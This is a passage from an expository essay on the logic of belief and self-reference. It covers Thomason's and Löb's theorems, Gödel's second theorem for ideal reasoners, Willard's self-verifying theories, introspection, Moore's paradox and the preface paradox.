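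Someone may suspect that all these results depend on contrived sentences like δ, which nobody would care to believe. But for a type 4 reasoner, the sentence "I am consistent" behaves just like δ. Such a reasoner can go through Gödel's argument about itself, so it believes that if it believes itself consistent, it is inconsistent. It also knows that an inconsistent reasoner believes everything, including that it is consistent. Putting these together, it believes

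¬B(⊥) ↔ ¬B(¬B(⊥)),

or in words, "I am consistent if and only if I do not believe that I am".

Such a reasoner can believe that it is *in*consistent without becoming inconsistent, but Smullyan shows that anyone who holds this belief has at least one false belief. A consistent type 4 reasoner without false beliefs therefore has no opinion on its own consistency.

### A consistent believer that believes itself consistent

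We can construct an ideal believer that has positive introspection, lacks some of a type 4 reasoner's knowledge of itself, and correctly believes in its own consistency.

At the first stage, the agent believes Q, the conditional B(φ) → φ for every sentence φ that does not contain B, and everything that follows from these. At each later stage, we add B(α) for every sentence α obtained so far, and everything that then follows. The agent believes all sentences that appear at some stage. It has deductive closure and positive introspection for the same reasons as the previous section's agent without believed soundness, which we also built in stages. Since 0 = 1 does not contain B, the agent believes B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. It also believes 0 ≠ 1, so it believes ¬B(0 = 1).

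To see that its beliefs are consistent, read B differently at each stage. At the first stage, let B be true of nothing, and at every later stage let it be true of exactly the sentences of the stage before. Then everything at each stage is true:

- Q is true, because it does not contain B.
- An added sentence B(α) is true, because α appeared at the stage before.
- A conditional B(φ) → φ could be false only if φ appeared at the stage before and is false. But everything at that stage was true on its own reading of B, and since φ does not contain B, a change of reading makes no difference to it. So φ is true.

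Each stage is therefore consistent. A contradiction among the agent's beliefs would follow from finitely many of them, and these would all appear at a single stage, so the agent is consistent too. When we read B correctly, as "the agent believes", its belief ¬B(0 = 1) is true, and so are all its other beliefs.

This agent trusts itself about all of arithmetic. The construction also works if the language has words for trains and times. Unlike Mary, the agent can then trust itself about the timetable in both directions without having any opinion on when the train leaves.

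By Gödel's theorem, the agent cannot be of type 4. It in fact lacks both of the general beliefs about its own reasoning, though we could give it either one. For example, we can add all sentences B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)) at the first stage. Each stage is closed under consequence, so these sentences are true on every reading we used, and the proof of consistency still works. The agent is then of type 3.

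Suppose instead that we add all sentences B(φ) → B(B(φ)). Some of these are false on the readings we used, because B(α) may appear only one stage after α. We can make them true by letting B also be true of every sentence formed by putting B, any number of times, in front of a sentence from the stage before. The old conditionals stay true, since every sentence this adds contains B. The resulting agent believes that it is consistent and has positive introspection. It fails only to believe that its beliefs are deductively closed, although they are.

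The only instances of B(φ → ψ) → (B(φ) → B(ψ)) that such an agent fails to believe are ones where it does not believe ψ. If it believes ψ, it also believes B(ψ), and the instance follows trivially. So the agent understands its actual beliefs, but it can't always tell what it *would* believe if it had others. Lines 3 to 7 of the proof of Löb's theorem consist of reasoning about such hypothetical beliefs.

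Not knowing that its beliefs are closed seems a minor drawback for an agent if it can then believe in its own consistency. This ignorance is harder to accept in an agent that can study its own design, because such an agent could discover that its beliefs are closed. An agent that builds its own successors would need to be able to study its design in this way.

### The same beliefs under another description

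A roundabout definition of provability due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser gives a similar result in arithmetic. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. It proves 0 ≠ 1, and it also proves, case by case, that no number smaller than the code of that proof codes a proof of 0 = 1, so any proof of 0 = 1 would have a larger code.

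Löb's theorem implies that a Rosser predicate cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Bernardi and Montagna found Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and that Arai found some that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3. These two kinds of predicate match the two ways of extending the agent built in stages.

Smullyan describes a reasoner of this sort, who remembers the order in which he came to believe things. He "believes φ first" if he believes φ at a time when he has not yet believed ¬φ. As long as he is consistent, the sentences he believes first are exactly the sentences he believes. Once he believes that 0 ≠ 1 and remembers that he has never believed 0 = 1, he can be sure that he will never believe 0 = 1 *first*. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out this belief, even though, if he is consistent, the belief is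 about exactly the set of sentences he believes. But the belief does not reassure him that he is consistent, because he could be just as sure of it if he were about to contradict himself.

Whether a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on how consistency is stated. Gödel stated it as the claim that some sentence is unprovable, without naming one. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) shows that a theory can satisfy even strengthened forms of the three conditions and still prove this version.

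### Theories that prove their own consistency

One can also keep the ordinary description of proof and give up some arithmetic. Dan Willard constructed such theories from 1993 on. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, calls them "self-justifying", and others call them self-verifying. Each is consistent and has an axiom to the effect of "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one".

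Such an axiom is easy to write down using the diagonal lemma. But adding it to Peano arithmetic produces a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore, by Gödel's second theorem, inconsistent. Willard set out to find how weak the arithmetic has to be for the axiom to be added without making the theory inconsistent.

The crucial question is which of three things the theory can prove: that every number has a successor, that any two numbers have a sum, and that any two numbers have a product. Q builds all three into its notation, since x′, x + y and x × y always stand for numbers. Willard's theories treat multiplication as a relation, "x times y is z". They contain the usual laws for this relation but do not prove that such a z always exists.

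How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. Ordinary proofs use modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. For these, Willard reports a result, going back to Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, that no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves even that every number has a successor. Some theories can prove their own consistency if they don't prove that successors, sums or products always exist. A tableau proof instead starts from the negation of the desired conclusion and breaks it into simpler parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableau proofs establish the same theorems without modus ponens, though often at much greater length. Some theories with successors and sums can prove that no *tableau* proof leads to 0 = 1, but most theories that also have products cannot.

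Tableaux help because D2 can fail for them. With ordinary proofs, joining proofs of φ and φ → ψ and adding one line gives a proof of ψ. A tableau proof of ψ exists as well, but it may be so long that a theory without products cannot prove that there is a number large enough to code it. The theory's theorems are closed under modus ponens, but the theory can't prove that they are. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the exceptions to the second theorem disappear if a tableau may use any sentence of the form φ ∨ ¬φ as an axiom. The new axioms add no theorems, but they shorten proofs, because splitting a tableau into a branch with φ and a branch with ¬φ can simulate modus ponens.

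The theories still prove counterparts of all theorems of Peano arithmetic that say every number has some mechanically checkable property, such as x + y = y + x. According to Willard, practical problems don't require short proofs that there are numbers with more digits than the universe has atoms, but a thinking being does need some grasp of its own consistency to explain to itself why its thinking is worth studying.

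The theories give less support to self-trust than Willard's point about huge numbers suggests, though the point is fair. The consistency statement is an axiom, not a result derived from other axioms, and our reason to believe it comes from a proof in ordinary, stronger arithmetic. Smullyan remarks that trusting a system because it proves its own consistency would be as foolish as trusting a person because they claim to be always truthful. An inconsistent system also proves its own consistency, since it proves everything. Likewise, Gödel's theorem is no reason to doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

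As a response to Thomason, Willard's approach amounts to not believing Q. The agent built in stages keeps Q and gives up a little self-knowledge instead. This seems better unless the agent needs that knowledge.

Peano arithmetic can also come close to proving its own consistency without giving anything up. Willard describes an observation by the logician Sergei Artemov. One can divide Peano arithmetic into a growing series of parts that together include all of it, so that Peano arithmetic proves, for each part, that this part does not lead to 0 = 1. It can't combine these infinitely many theorems into one. Likewise, an agent could be confident about every limited set of its premises without being confident about all of them at once.

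### Provability as a model of belief

Provability is a good model of belief in the sense of commitment. It also shows that a type 4 reasoner can be consistent. If we read B as provability in Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic is a type 4 reasoner, and D1, D2 and D3 are theorems about it.

We know the complete logic of this reasoner. In 1976 Solovay proved that the modal logic GL contains exactly the general principles about provability that Peano arithmetic proves. GL's characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in the form B(B(φ) → φ) → B(φ). *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox* recommends an extension of GL as a logic of knowledge for an idealized mathematician. The extension keeps factivity but has Löb's axiom in place of the assumption that the mathematician knows factivity holds.

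One odd consequence of modelling ordinary belief as provability is that a consistent type 4 reasoner can never believe, of any sentence φ, that it does not believe φ. Mary, by contrast, can easily believe that she has no opinion on whether the number of passengers on the train is even. The reasoner knows that if it were inconsistent, it would believe every sentence, including φ. So if it believed ¬B(φ), it would infer that it is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent. Negative introspection therefore fails for every sentence that such a reasoner does not believe.

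The principle behind Löb's theorem is more plausible for proof than for belief. Peano arithmetic can establish something only by proving it from the axioms, so it is not too surprising that it proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ. But Mary may think that she is reliable about trains because she has been right about them for years. This evidence has nothing to do with tonight's train, and it should not lead her to conclude that the train leaves at 11:40.

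Provability also leaves out some of the commitments of a person who accepts a theory. *Three Solutions to the Knower Paradox* takes up the logician John Myhill's argument that someone who uses the methods of Peano arithmetic, and can say what they are, is committed to the claim that these methods never lead to a false statement. Reflection principles express this commitment, but Peano arithmetic does not prove them.

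Finally, Prov is defined in terms of a list of axioms and rules, and D2 and D3 hold because Peano arithmetic can prove facts about that list. A person has no such list for their own beliefs. When Mary assumes that she draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs, or that she notices everything she believes, she is making a claim about her own mind that may be wrong.

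## Deductive closure and introspection

One response to Thomason's theorem is that it applies to no actual person, because ideal believers are logically omniscient and people are far from it. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic should thereby know all its theorems. Such a person would know the prime factors of every number, however large, as soon as they understood addition, multiplication and induction.

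But the proof uses so little logic that a patient person can follow it as far as the contradictory beliefs B(δ) and ¬B(δ). Only the last step, which derives every sentence from a contradiction, is unrealistic, because nobody believes every sentence. So limited reasoners who believe the premises, and who notice what they come to believe, avoid contradictory beliefs only until they work through the proof.

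Some philosophers deny that closure is even an ideal. In *Deductive closure*, Levi (2012) reviews a long disagreement with Henry Kyburg over whether full beliefs should be closed under consequence. *Against Deductive Closure* argues that closure conflicts with a plausible view of which factors determine whether a belief is rational. Kyburg's best-known worry was that small risks of error add up when one combines many premises. This worry is about degrees of belief, and it gives little reason to reject closure here, because the proof combines only two premises and one is a theorem of arithmetic.

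### What commitment does to introspection

The usual reply to the objection from omniscience is to read belief as commitment, as Roy Cook does in *Two paradoxes of belief*. Closure then holds more or less by definition.

But if we change the meaning of "believes" to save closure, we have to reconsider positive introspection. Mary accepts Euclid's axioms, so she is committed to the theorem about the angles of a triangle. Positive introspection would also require her to be committed to the claim that she is committed to the theorem, but the axioms are about points and lines, and nothing about Mary follows from them.

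She also has to believe that she accepts the axioms and be committed to the claim that the theorem follows from them. If she believes Q, she is already committed to that claim, because Q proves every particular fact about which lists of formulas are proofs. So an agent that believes Q has positive introspection for all its commitments if it notices its explicit beliefs, including the beliefs it forms by noticing. This demand is much smaller than it first seemed, and a person could come close to meeting it.

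### A contradiction without closure

According to the original 2001 abstract, Charles Cross's *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* shows that one can obtain a result like Thomason's without assuming that belief is closed "or ideal in any other way". Cross later changed "show" to "assert" and referred readers to an erratum on his website for corrections to Lemmas 1 to 4 and Theorem 2, so the theorem as printed in the journal is not a reliable version to cite.

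Cross's work on knowledge suggests how such a theorem could be true, despite the earlier example of a consistent agent that satisfies every condition except closure. A companion paper, also from 2001, is about "knowledge-plus", which covers whatever is derivable from something the agent knows, however poor the agent is at logic.

That paper also needed a correction. According to the summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, the 2012 version adds the assumption that derivability is transitive, meaning that for all x, y and z, if y is derivable from x and z from y, then z is derivable from x. Mathematicians take this for granted, but it is a generalization about all sentences, and Q lacks the induction normally used to prove it.

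The same idea yields a simple result about belief. Let B now stand for explicit belief only, and let C(φ) mean that φ follows from some sentence the agent explicitly believes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ε for which Q proves ε ↔ ¬C(ε). Let θ be the single sentence "Q, and if C(ε), then ε". Suppose the agent believes θ and, having noticed this, also believes B(θ). It doesn't need to have any other beliefs or draw any conclusions.

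1. From θ it follows that C(ε) → ¬C(ε), hence that ¬C(ε), and hence that ε. These are the steps of Thomason's proof with C in place of B.
2. So ε follows from θ. This is a particular fact about a finite proof, so Q proves it.
3. Q and B(θ) therefore imply C(ε).
4. But θ implies ¬C(ε), and θ includes Q. So θ and B(θ) cannot both be true.

The agent's two beliefs contradict each other, and the false one is θ, since the agent does believe θ. It does not follow that the agent believes everything, or even that 0 = 1, because it may never combine the two beliefs.

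Trust in conclusions the agent has not drawn replaces closure. The earlier agent without closure stayed consistent by trusting only its explicit beliefs. That position is awkward on reflection, because anyone who thinks that all their beliefs are true, and that valid reasoning never leads from truth to falsehood, ought to think that whatever follows from their beliefs is also true.

*The Paradox of the Knower revisited* (2014) suggests that the debate about closure bears on whether the knower paradox concerns a "thin" notion of knowledge, divorced from evidence and justification. C is thin, since a sentence can follow from what Mary believes without her ever considering it. The contradiction, however, is between θ and B(θ), which are explicit beliefs. This answers the possible objection that a paradox about thin belief doesn't bear on belief proper.

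### Noticing what one believes

*Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) allows that an agent may not notice its explicit beliefs. The paper grants that "I believe that it is raining, but I don't believe that I believe it" sounds absurd, but points out that the absurdity disappears in the third person. Saying that Mary believes something without believing that she does is not strange. On the paper's analysis, Mary believes that she believes p only if a further belief, about her own belief, accompanies her belief in p. This further belief need not occur, so the paper rejects positive introspection as an axiom.

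The argument is convincing if beliefs are occurrences, like thoughts that cross the mind, but less so if believing is a matter of how one would answer a question. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that when somebody asks whether we think there will be a war, we consider the prospects for war rather than look inward. If Mary can answer "Is p true?", she can answer "Do you believe p?" in the same way, so on this view she hardly needs an extra belief that she believes p.

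Evans's procedure can lead Thomason's agent to contradictory conclusions about its own beliefs. Once the agent has derived δ, it can answer the question of whether it believes δ by considering whether δ is true, and conclude that it does believe δ. But it has also derived that it does not believe δ.

Timothy Williamson has the best-known argument against the idea that we can always know our own mental states. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon, while attending all morning to how they feel. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it. Knowledge has to be reliable, and their feelings and confidence hardly change from one millisecond to the next. If they had stopped feeling cold a millisecond later, their nearly identical confidence then would be misplaced, so they would not have been reliable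 enough to know a moment earlier. Therefore, if they know at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold at the next. Repeating this step through the morning implies that they feel cold at noon, which is false. So at some moment they feel cold without being in a position to know it.

The argument applies to any state that can come or go gradually, including belief. Over an evening, Mary may gradually stop believing that the last train leaves at 11:40. At some moment she will still believe it without being in a position to know that she does.

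Yet positive introspection, as Thomason's theorem uses it, requires only that when Mary believes something, she also *believe* that she believes it. Williamson's step from one moment to the next depends on the reliability of knowledge, and belief may be unreliable. Mary could satisfy B(φ) → B(B(φ)) by continuing to believe that she believes φ for a short time after she has stopped believing it, though she would then be briefly mistaken. Williamson's argument also relies on borderline cases, and the agent's belief in δ is not borderline, because the agent has just proved δ from premises it accepts. A defender of the theorem can therefore accept Williamson's whole argument and still ask why the agent should overlook this particular belief.

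An agent that fails to notice that it believes δ will, by the earlier steps, believe that it does not. If someone then tells it that it does believe δ, and it accepts this without revising another belief, its beliefs become inconsistent.

### Noticing what one does not believe

Negative introspection demands more than positive introspection, which requires an agent to attend to a belief it has. To notice that it lacks a belief, an ideal believer has to establish that the sentence in question does not follow from its beliefs.

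Negative introspection also yields believed soundness, the premise of Thomason's theorem that looks most like vanity. We derived it for KD45 by considering separately the sentences the agent believes and those it does not. An agent can therefore have believed soundness without having formed a favorable opinion of itself. It also follows that a consistent ideal believer that accepts Q cannot have both positive and negative introspection.

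A direct proof shows what each kind of introspection contributes. The agent accepts δ ↔ ¬B(δ). Suppose it does not believe δ. Then by negative introspection it believes ¬B(δ), so it also believes δ, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore believes δ, and so it also believes ¬B(δ), which is false. Positive introspection adds the belief B(δ), which makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent.

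An ideal believer that accepts Q and has negative introspection is thus always wrong about something, with or without positive introspection. Positive introspection alone does not force error, since the agent built in stages without believed soundness has it and makes no mistakes. If we must give up one of the two, it should clearly be negative introspection.

Perlis reaches a similar result by identifying a reasoner's beliefs with the theorems of a theory. He calls the theory "fully introspective" if it proves B(φ) exactly when it proves φ, and proves ¬B(φ) whenever it does not prove φ. Every such theory that can form the sentence δ is inconsistent, by the same two-case argument. He doesn't list closure as a condition because theorems are already closed under deduction.

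Perlis knew before proving this that such a consistent reasoner could not be a machine. If a program could list the reasoner's beliefs, we could decide whether it believes φ by waiting for B(φ) or ¬B(φ) to appear in the list, but no consistent theory containing Q has a decidable set of theorems. He asked whether full introspection might still be possible in principle for a reasoner whose beliefs no program could list, and the theorem rules that out too.

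Some negative introspection is nevertheless useful. Perlis borrows an example from the computer scientist Robert Moore. People asked whether they have an elder brother can reason that if they had one, they would believe they did, that they do not believe this, and so that they have none. This reasoning requires a belief of the form ¬B(φ). Perlis concludes that agents must find practical ways to tell that they lack a belief, since they can't do it by perfect introspection.

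These failures can, however, be confined to sentences about belief. We start with Q and any consistent stock of beliefs about brothers and trains, none of which contains B. For every sentence φ without B that does not follow from this stock, we add ¬B(φ). We then proceed in stages as before. If we interpret B at each stage as we did for the agent that believes itself consistent, everything we add is true under every interpretation of the other words that makes the stock true. So the additions never lead to new conclusions about brothers or trains, and no ¬B(φ) becomes false.

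The resulting agent is consistent, deductively closed and positively introspective, and it accepts Q. It also knows exactly which questions about the world outside its mind it has no opinion on. It can conclude that it has no elder brother. A program could list a useful part of the agent's beliefs, but not all of them.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* considers keeping both kinds of introspection and relaxing another axiom instead. For knowledge, one would drop factivity, and both kinds of introspection could then "live harmoniously with self-reference". For belief, one would drop the axiom that beliefs are consistent, but the logic would then describe agents who sometimes contradict themselves rather than set a standard for good reasoning. In fact, if closure and both kinds of introspection remain, the derivation above still goes through, and the agent believes every sentence, not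 just an occasional contradiction. The theory itself is consistent only because it no longer requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent.

### Cook's paradoxes

Cook's *Two paradoxes of belief* examines two ways in which someone might be infallible about what they do not believe. The first is that if they believe they do not believe φ, then they do not believe φ: B(¬B(φ)) → ¬B(φ). The second is negative introspection, which means that if they do not believe φ, they believe that they do not believe it: ¬B(φ) → B(¬B(φ)). Cook combines each with closure and with a rule that the believer believes whatever we can prove, including what we prove about the believer.

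His sentence S, "It is not the case that I believe S", is δ here. Since the agent believes δ ↔ ¬B(δ), closure gives B(δ) ↔ B(¬B(δ)). This is the shared step in the table.

| | Never wrong about what it does not believe | Never misses what it does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose | B(δ) | ¬B(δ) |
| Then | B(¬B(δ)), by the shared step | B(¬B(δ)), by negative introspection |
| Hence | ¬B(δ), because the agent is never wrong | B(δ), by the shared step |
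| So we have proved | ¬B(δ) | B(δ) |
| The agent believes what we have proved | B(¬B(δ)) | B(B(δ)) |
| Contradiction | B(δ) follows by the shared step. | B(¬B(δ)) follows by the shared step, so the agent has contradictory beliefs. |

The Oxford University Press post gives only the argument in the middle column. Cook leaves the other argument to the reader, hinting that it also requires assuming that the agent's beliefs are consistent. He also asks whether positive introspection would cause a similar problem when combined with the other assumptions. It would, because the agent would then be a type 4 reasoner that believes itself consistent.

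The middle column doesn't support Cook's conclusion from the puzzles that an ideal believer always has some wrong beliefs about what it does not believe, and always overlooks something it does not believe. The agent built in stages has only true beliefs, so it is never wrong about what it does not believe. It escapes the paradox because it does not believe everything we can prove from that fact. Being never wrong in this way is what Smullyan meant by never being peculiar. As with his reasoners, this is harmless unless the agent believes it of itself.

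However, an agent cannot have both kinds of infallibility. If it is never wrong, the middle column gives ¬B(δ), and if it never misses anything, the right-hand column gives B(δ). This contradiction does not require the agent to believe anything we have proved about it. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, prove a version in which the self-reference arises by chance. Suppose Ann's strangest belief is that she does not hold her strangest belief to be true. A contradiction follows if she is always right about her own beliefs and always notices when she lacks one, as game theorists standardly assume. The argument uses negative introspection instead of Cook's rule about provable sentences, which would not help here because no theorem of logic establishes what Ann's strangest belief is.

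Versions of some of these puzzles go back to the fourteenth-century logician Jean Buridan. Holliday and Pacuit call "Ann does not believe this sentence is true" the Buridan–Burge sentence, after Buridan and the philosopher Tyler Burge, who wrote about it in 1978.

### Belief without classical logic

Philosophers who discuss the surprise test, a relative of the surprise hanging, have blamed closure, the principle that we can know what we know, and even the principle that every statement is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* takes such proposals as a sign of the problem's depth, "or at least desperation". In *Paradox and Belief* (2011) and a 2012 article, Caie explores the most radical of these options for belief, which is to keep the principles of rational belief and give up classical logic for some statements about what an agent believes.

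His paradox is about what an agent *ought* to believe, so it doesn't depend on logical omniscience. It involves three principles:

- Rationality requires that if one believes φ, one does not believe ¬φ.
- If one's evidence makes φ certain, rationality requires that one believe φ.
- An agent that has not been irrational so far can always go on meeting the requirements of rationality.

An agent called Alpha considers the sentence β, "Alpha does not believe that β is true". Alpha understands what β means and always knows whether it believes that β is true. If Alpha does not believe that β is true, it knows this, so its evidence makes β certain and it ought to believe that β is true. If Alpha does believe that β is true, its evidence makes it certain that β is not true, so it ought to believe that β is not true and stop believing that β is true. Alpha therefore violates a requirement in either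 case, even though it has done nothing wrong beforehand.

The argument assumes that Alpha either believes that β is true or does not. Caie proposes that this assumption may be mistaken, and adapts three existing treatments of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". On a paracomplete view, one does not accept that Alpha either believes it or doesn't. On a supervaluationist view, one accepts that Alpha either does or doesn't, but rejects the inference from "each case leads to trouble" to "there is trouble". On a paraconsistent view, Alpha both believes it and does not, but this contradiction does not imply everything else.

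The paracomplete view would also block Thomason's proof. In that proof, the agent concludes ¬B(δ) from B(δ) → ¬B(δ), which assumes that B(δ) is either true or false. The agent must also reason non-classically, because a classical agent would still take this step. The derivation of believed soundness from negative introspection fails too, because it assumes that the agent either believes φ or does not. Jerzak extends the approach to knowledge by combining Caie's work with Hartry Field's theory of truth.

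Caie argues that those who already give up classical logic because of the liar paradox should give it up here as well, though he does not claim that classical logic is false. He holds that, other things being equal, we should prefer a description of an agent's mind on which the agent is more rational. Someone who thinks that classical logic holds everywhere has a reason to reject the description that makes Alpha rational, but someone who already allows exceptions does not have that reason.

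A considerable drawback of the proposal is that, as Caie admits, it may be incompatible with "atomistic" theories of mind. On these theories, for each thing a person believes there is a separate state in the head with exactly that content, as if the person kept a list. It is hard to see how there could fail to be a fact about whether an item is on the list. Caie finds his proposal easier to combine with "holistic" theories, on which a person has a single overall state that divides possible worlds into those it allows and those it excludes, and particular beliefs are ways of describing that state.

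This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use the proposal against Thomason, whose believer has attitudes to sentences. Reading belief as commitment does not help, because whether a sentence follows from a given list is a question of arithmetic, and few people who give up classical logic in response to the liar paradox want to give it up in arithmetic.

A further difficulty is what attitude to take to paradoxical sentences. Those who favor a paracomplete treatment of the liar usually recommend rejecting both the sentence and its negation. But if Alpha rejects β, then Alpha does not believe that β is true, so β is true and Alpha can see that it is, which brings the paradox back. Caie argues that all the standard recommendations fail in some such way, and that the non-classical status of a sentence must be matched by the mental state of whoever considers it. On the paracomplete view, this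 means we cannot accept that a rational person thinking about the liar either believes it or does not. It is hard to know how to follow this advice, or how to tell whether one has succeeded.

Caie also thinks that beliefs of this kind could still explain what people do. But the worry that they couldn't remains pressing for Alpha. If we wired a lamp to light up exactly when Alpha believes that β is true, the lamp would presumably be either on or off. A defender of Caie's view has to say that the lamp's state is as indeterminate as the belief, or that no such wiring is possible.

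Given these costs, the classical options look better than Caie allows. The most natural one restricts the principle about evidence. Alpha's evidence for β would disappear if Alpha came to believe that β is true in response to it. Similarly, someone in a silent room can have conclusive evidence that nobody has spoken but can't truthfully say so aloud, and we don't fault them for keeping quiet.

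## Believing that one's own beliefs are true

Believed soundness follows from negative introspection, but this is a poor reason to accept it, because negative introspection is the less plausible claim. The philosophers who wanted believed soundness in the logic of belief had a better reason, drawn from a puzzle of G. E. Moore's.

### The argument from Moore's paradox

In the 1940s Moore drew attention to sentences like "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining". Nobody can sincerely assert this, yet it doesn't contradict itself, because it is true whenever the speaker wrongly believes that it is raining. "It is raining, and I don't believe that it is" is odd in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore explained this oddity by saying that someone who asserts a sentence implies, but doesn't assert, that she believes it.

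Believing such a sentence seems as bad as asserting it, so an ideal believer should not believe it. Van Fraassen (2022), in *A Landscape of Logics Beyond the Deduction Theorem (and Moore's Paradox)*, reconstructs the step from this to believed soundness as follows: whatever I believe, I believe to be true, so I do not believe "I believe φ, and φ is false", because I believe its negation, "if I believe φ, then φ". He reports that Hintikka, Thomason and Cross all accepted believed soundness with Moore's paradox in mind.

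The last step is unjustified because not believing a sentence is different from believing its negation. Mary, for example, has no opinion on whether the number of passengers is even. Moore's paradox gives her a reason not to believe "I believe the train leaves at 11:40, and it doesn't", but no reason to think she would be right about the train if she had an opinion.

Believing B(δ) → δ leads Thomason's agent to believe "δ, and I don't believe it", which is the kind of belief that believed soundness was supposed to prevent. So an agent that wants to avoid Moore's paradox has a reason to reject believed soundness, at least for δ.

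Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, calls a sentence Moorean if it is consistent but cannot be true when the agent believes it. He proves that an ideal believer with consistent beliefs believes no Moorean sentences if it has the property that whenever it believes that it does not believe φ, it does not believe φ. Suppose α is Moorean. Then α implies that the agent does not believe α. If the agent believed α, it would therefore also believe that it does not believe α, and by the property it would not believe α, which is a contradiction. Conversely, an agent without this property believes both φ and ¬B(φ) for some φ, which is Moore's paradox again. The property is weaker than positive introspection, and an agent can have it without believing any sentence of the form B(φ) → φ that does not follow from its other beliefs.

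This is the property that Smullyan calls never being peculiar. Rieger writes belief as an operator, and his logic contains Rule N, so his ideal believer also believes that it is never peculiar. Cook's argument shows that this combination is inconsistent when belief is a predicate and the theory includes arithmetic. An agent can safely avoid Moorean beliefs, as the agents built in stages do, but it can't also believe in general that it avoids them, unless it knows less about its reasoning than Rule N requires.

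### Two consequence relations

Van Fraassen keeps the idea behind believed soundness but drops the conditional. Someone who says that it is raining and then denies believing it has not contradicted herself, since both statements could be true. But she is incoherent, because her first statement expressed the belief she then denies. The link between "it is raining" and "I believe that it is raining" is therefore pragmatic rather than logical, and van Fraassen defines a separate consequence relation for such links.

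A sentence φ is a *semantic* consequence of some premises if φ is true whenever all of them are. It is a *doxastic* consequence of them if every agent of the relevant kind who believes all of them also believes φ. The relevant agents are ideal believers he calls self-transparent, meaning that they believe "I believe φ" exactly when they believe φ. For them, "it is raining" and "I believe that it is raining" are doxastic consequences of each other, though neither is a semantic consequence of the other.

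In ordinary logic, if ψ follows from φ, then "if φ, then ψ" follows from no premises. Doxastic consequence does not allow this step. A self-transparent believer can infer φ from "I believe φ" without believing "if I believe φ, then φ". Van Fraassen gives an example of an argument that the step would allow. Suppose I believe that God exists. Then God exists. So if I believe that God exists, God exists. But I do believe it, so God exists.

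Reasoning by cases fails as well. A believer may infer "I believe that it is raining in Peking" from "it is raining in Peking", and "I believe that it is not raining in Peking" from "it is not raining in Peking". Since it is either raining there or not, if she could combine the two inferences, she would have an opinion on the weather in Peking regardless of her evidence.

The mistake in both cases is to apply a rule for beliefs to a supposition. Someone who merely supposes that it is raining in Peking does not have a belief about it that they could notice.

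This distinction removes line 2 of Thomason's proof. The agent may infer δ from B(δ), but it may not assume B(δ) → δ. The agent built in stages without believed soundness is self-transparent in this way, even though its language has a belief predicate. It has positive introspection, and since all its beliefs are true, it believes B(φ) only when it believes φ.

Van Fraassen states his logic for an operator and remarks that the discussion carries over to a predicate with the necessary changes. One large change is that the agent can no longer know the whole theory about itself, although the rules for passing between φ and B(φ) remain. His logic proves that the agent's beliefs are consistent, closed and introspective, and it requires the agent to believe every theorem. If the same logic used a predicate and included arithmetic, the agent would be a type 4 reasoner that believes itself consistent,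 and so would believe everything.

Suppose Mary constructs a theory of how John's beliefs cohere, including the coherence that Moore's paradox requires. This need not lead to a contradiction, because John need not believe Mary's theory. But van Fraassen admits that Thomason's conclusion returns if the theorist identifies herself as the subject. Mary believes the theory, so if it is about her, its subject believes it too, and the previous paragraph shows how Thomason's conclusion can then follow.

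In a prize lecture in *Logic and the Self*, van Fraassen (2012) concludes that a scientist who had an adequate and complete representation of cognition, and took it to apply to himself, would find that he had contradicted himself. He exempts models of particular skills, quoting the mathematician Gerrit Mannoury's remark that one can filet a fish but not the universe. The theorems do not support so broad a conclusion. Peano arithmetic contains an exact description of how it reaches its own theorems, the formula Prov, and no contradiction follows. A contradiction would follow if Peano arithmetic also proved that this way of reaching theorems is consistent. A scientist might therefore accept a complete account of how he forms his beliefs, as long as he does not also accept that they are free of contradiction.

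### The author's preface

The best-known argument that a rational person should not think all their beliefs are true is the preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965. In *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, Lissia and Sprenger (2024) illustrate it with a historian called Jay, who has carefully checked every claim in his new book and believes each one. He knows that he is fallible, so he writes in the preface that such a long work is bound to contain some error. He seems entirely reasonable, yet his beliefs cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99 percent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 percent.

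Jay's denial does not count against believed soundness, which consists of separate beliefs of the form "if I believe φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. He denies the generalization "everything I believe is true", or at least its restriction to his book. He still accepts the conditional for each claim in the book, because he believes the claim and therefore also the weaker statement that if he believes it, it is true.

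Nobody can rationally deny any of these conditionals. A conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so denying "if I believe φ, then φ" means asserting "I believe φ, and φ is false", which is Moore's paradox. Perlis similarly observes that a reasoner that thinks some of its beliefs are false can never give an example, because it stops holding a belief once it sees that the belief is false. A rational person who doesn't accept such a conditional can only have no opinion on it, and that is possible only if they don't already believe φ.

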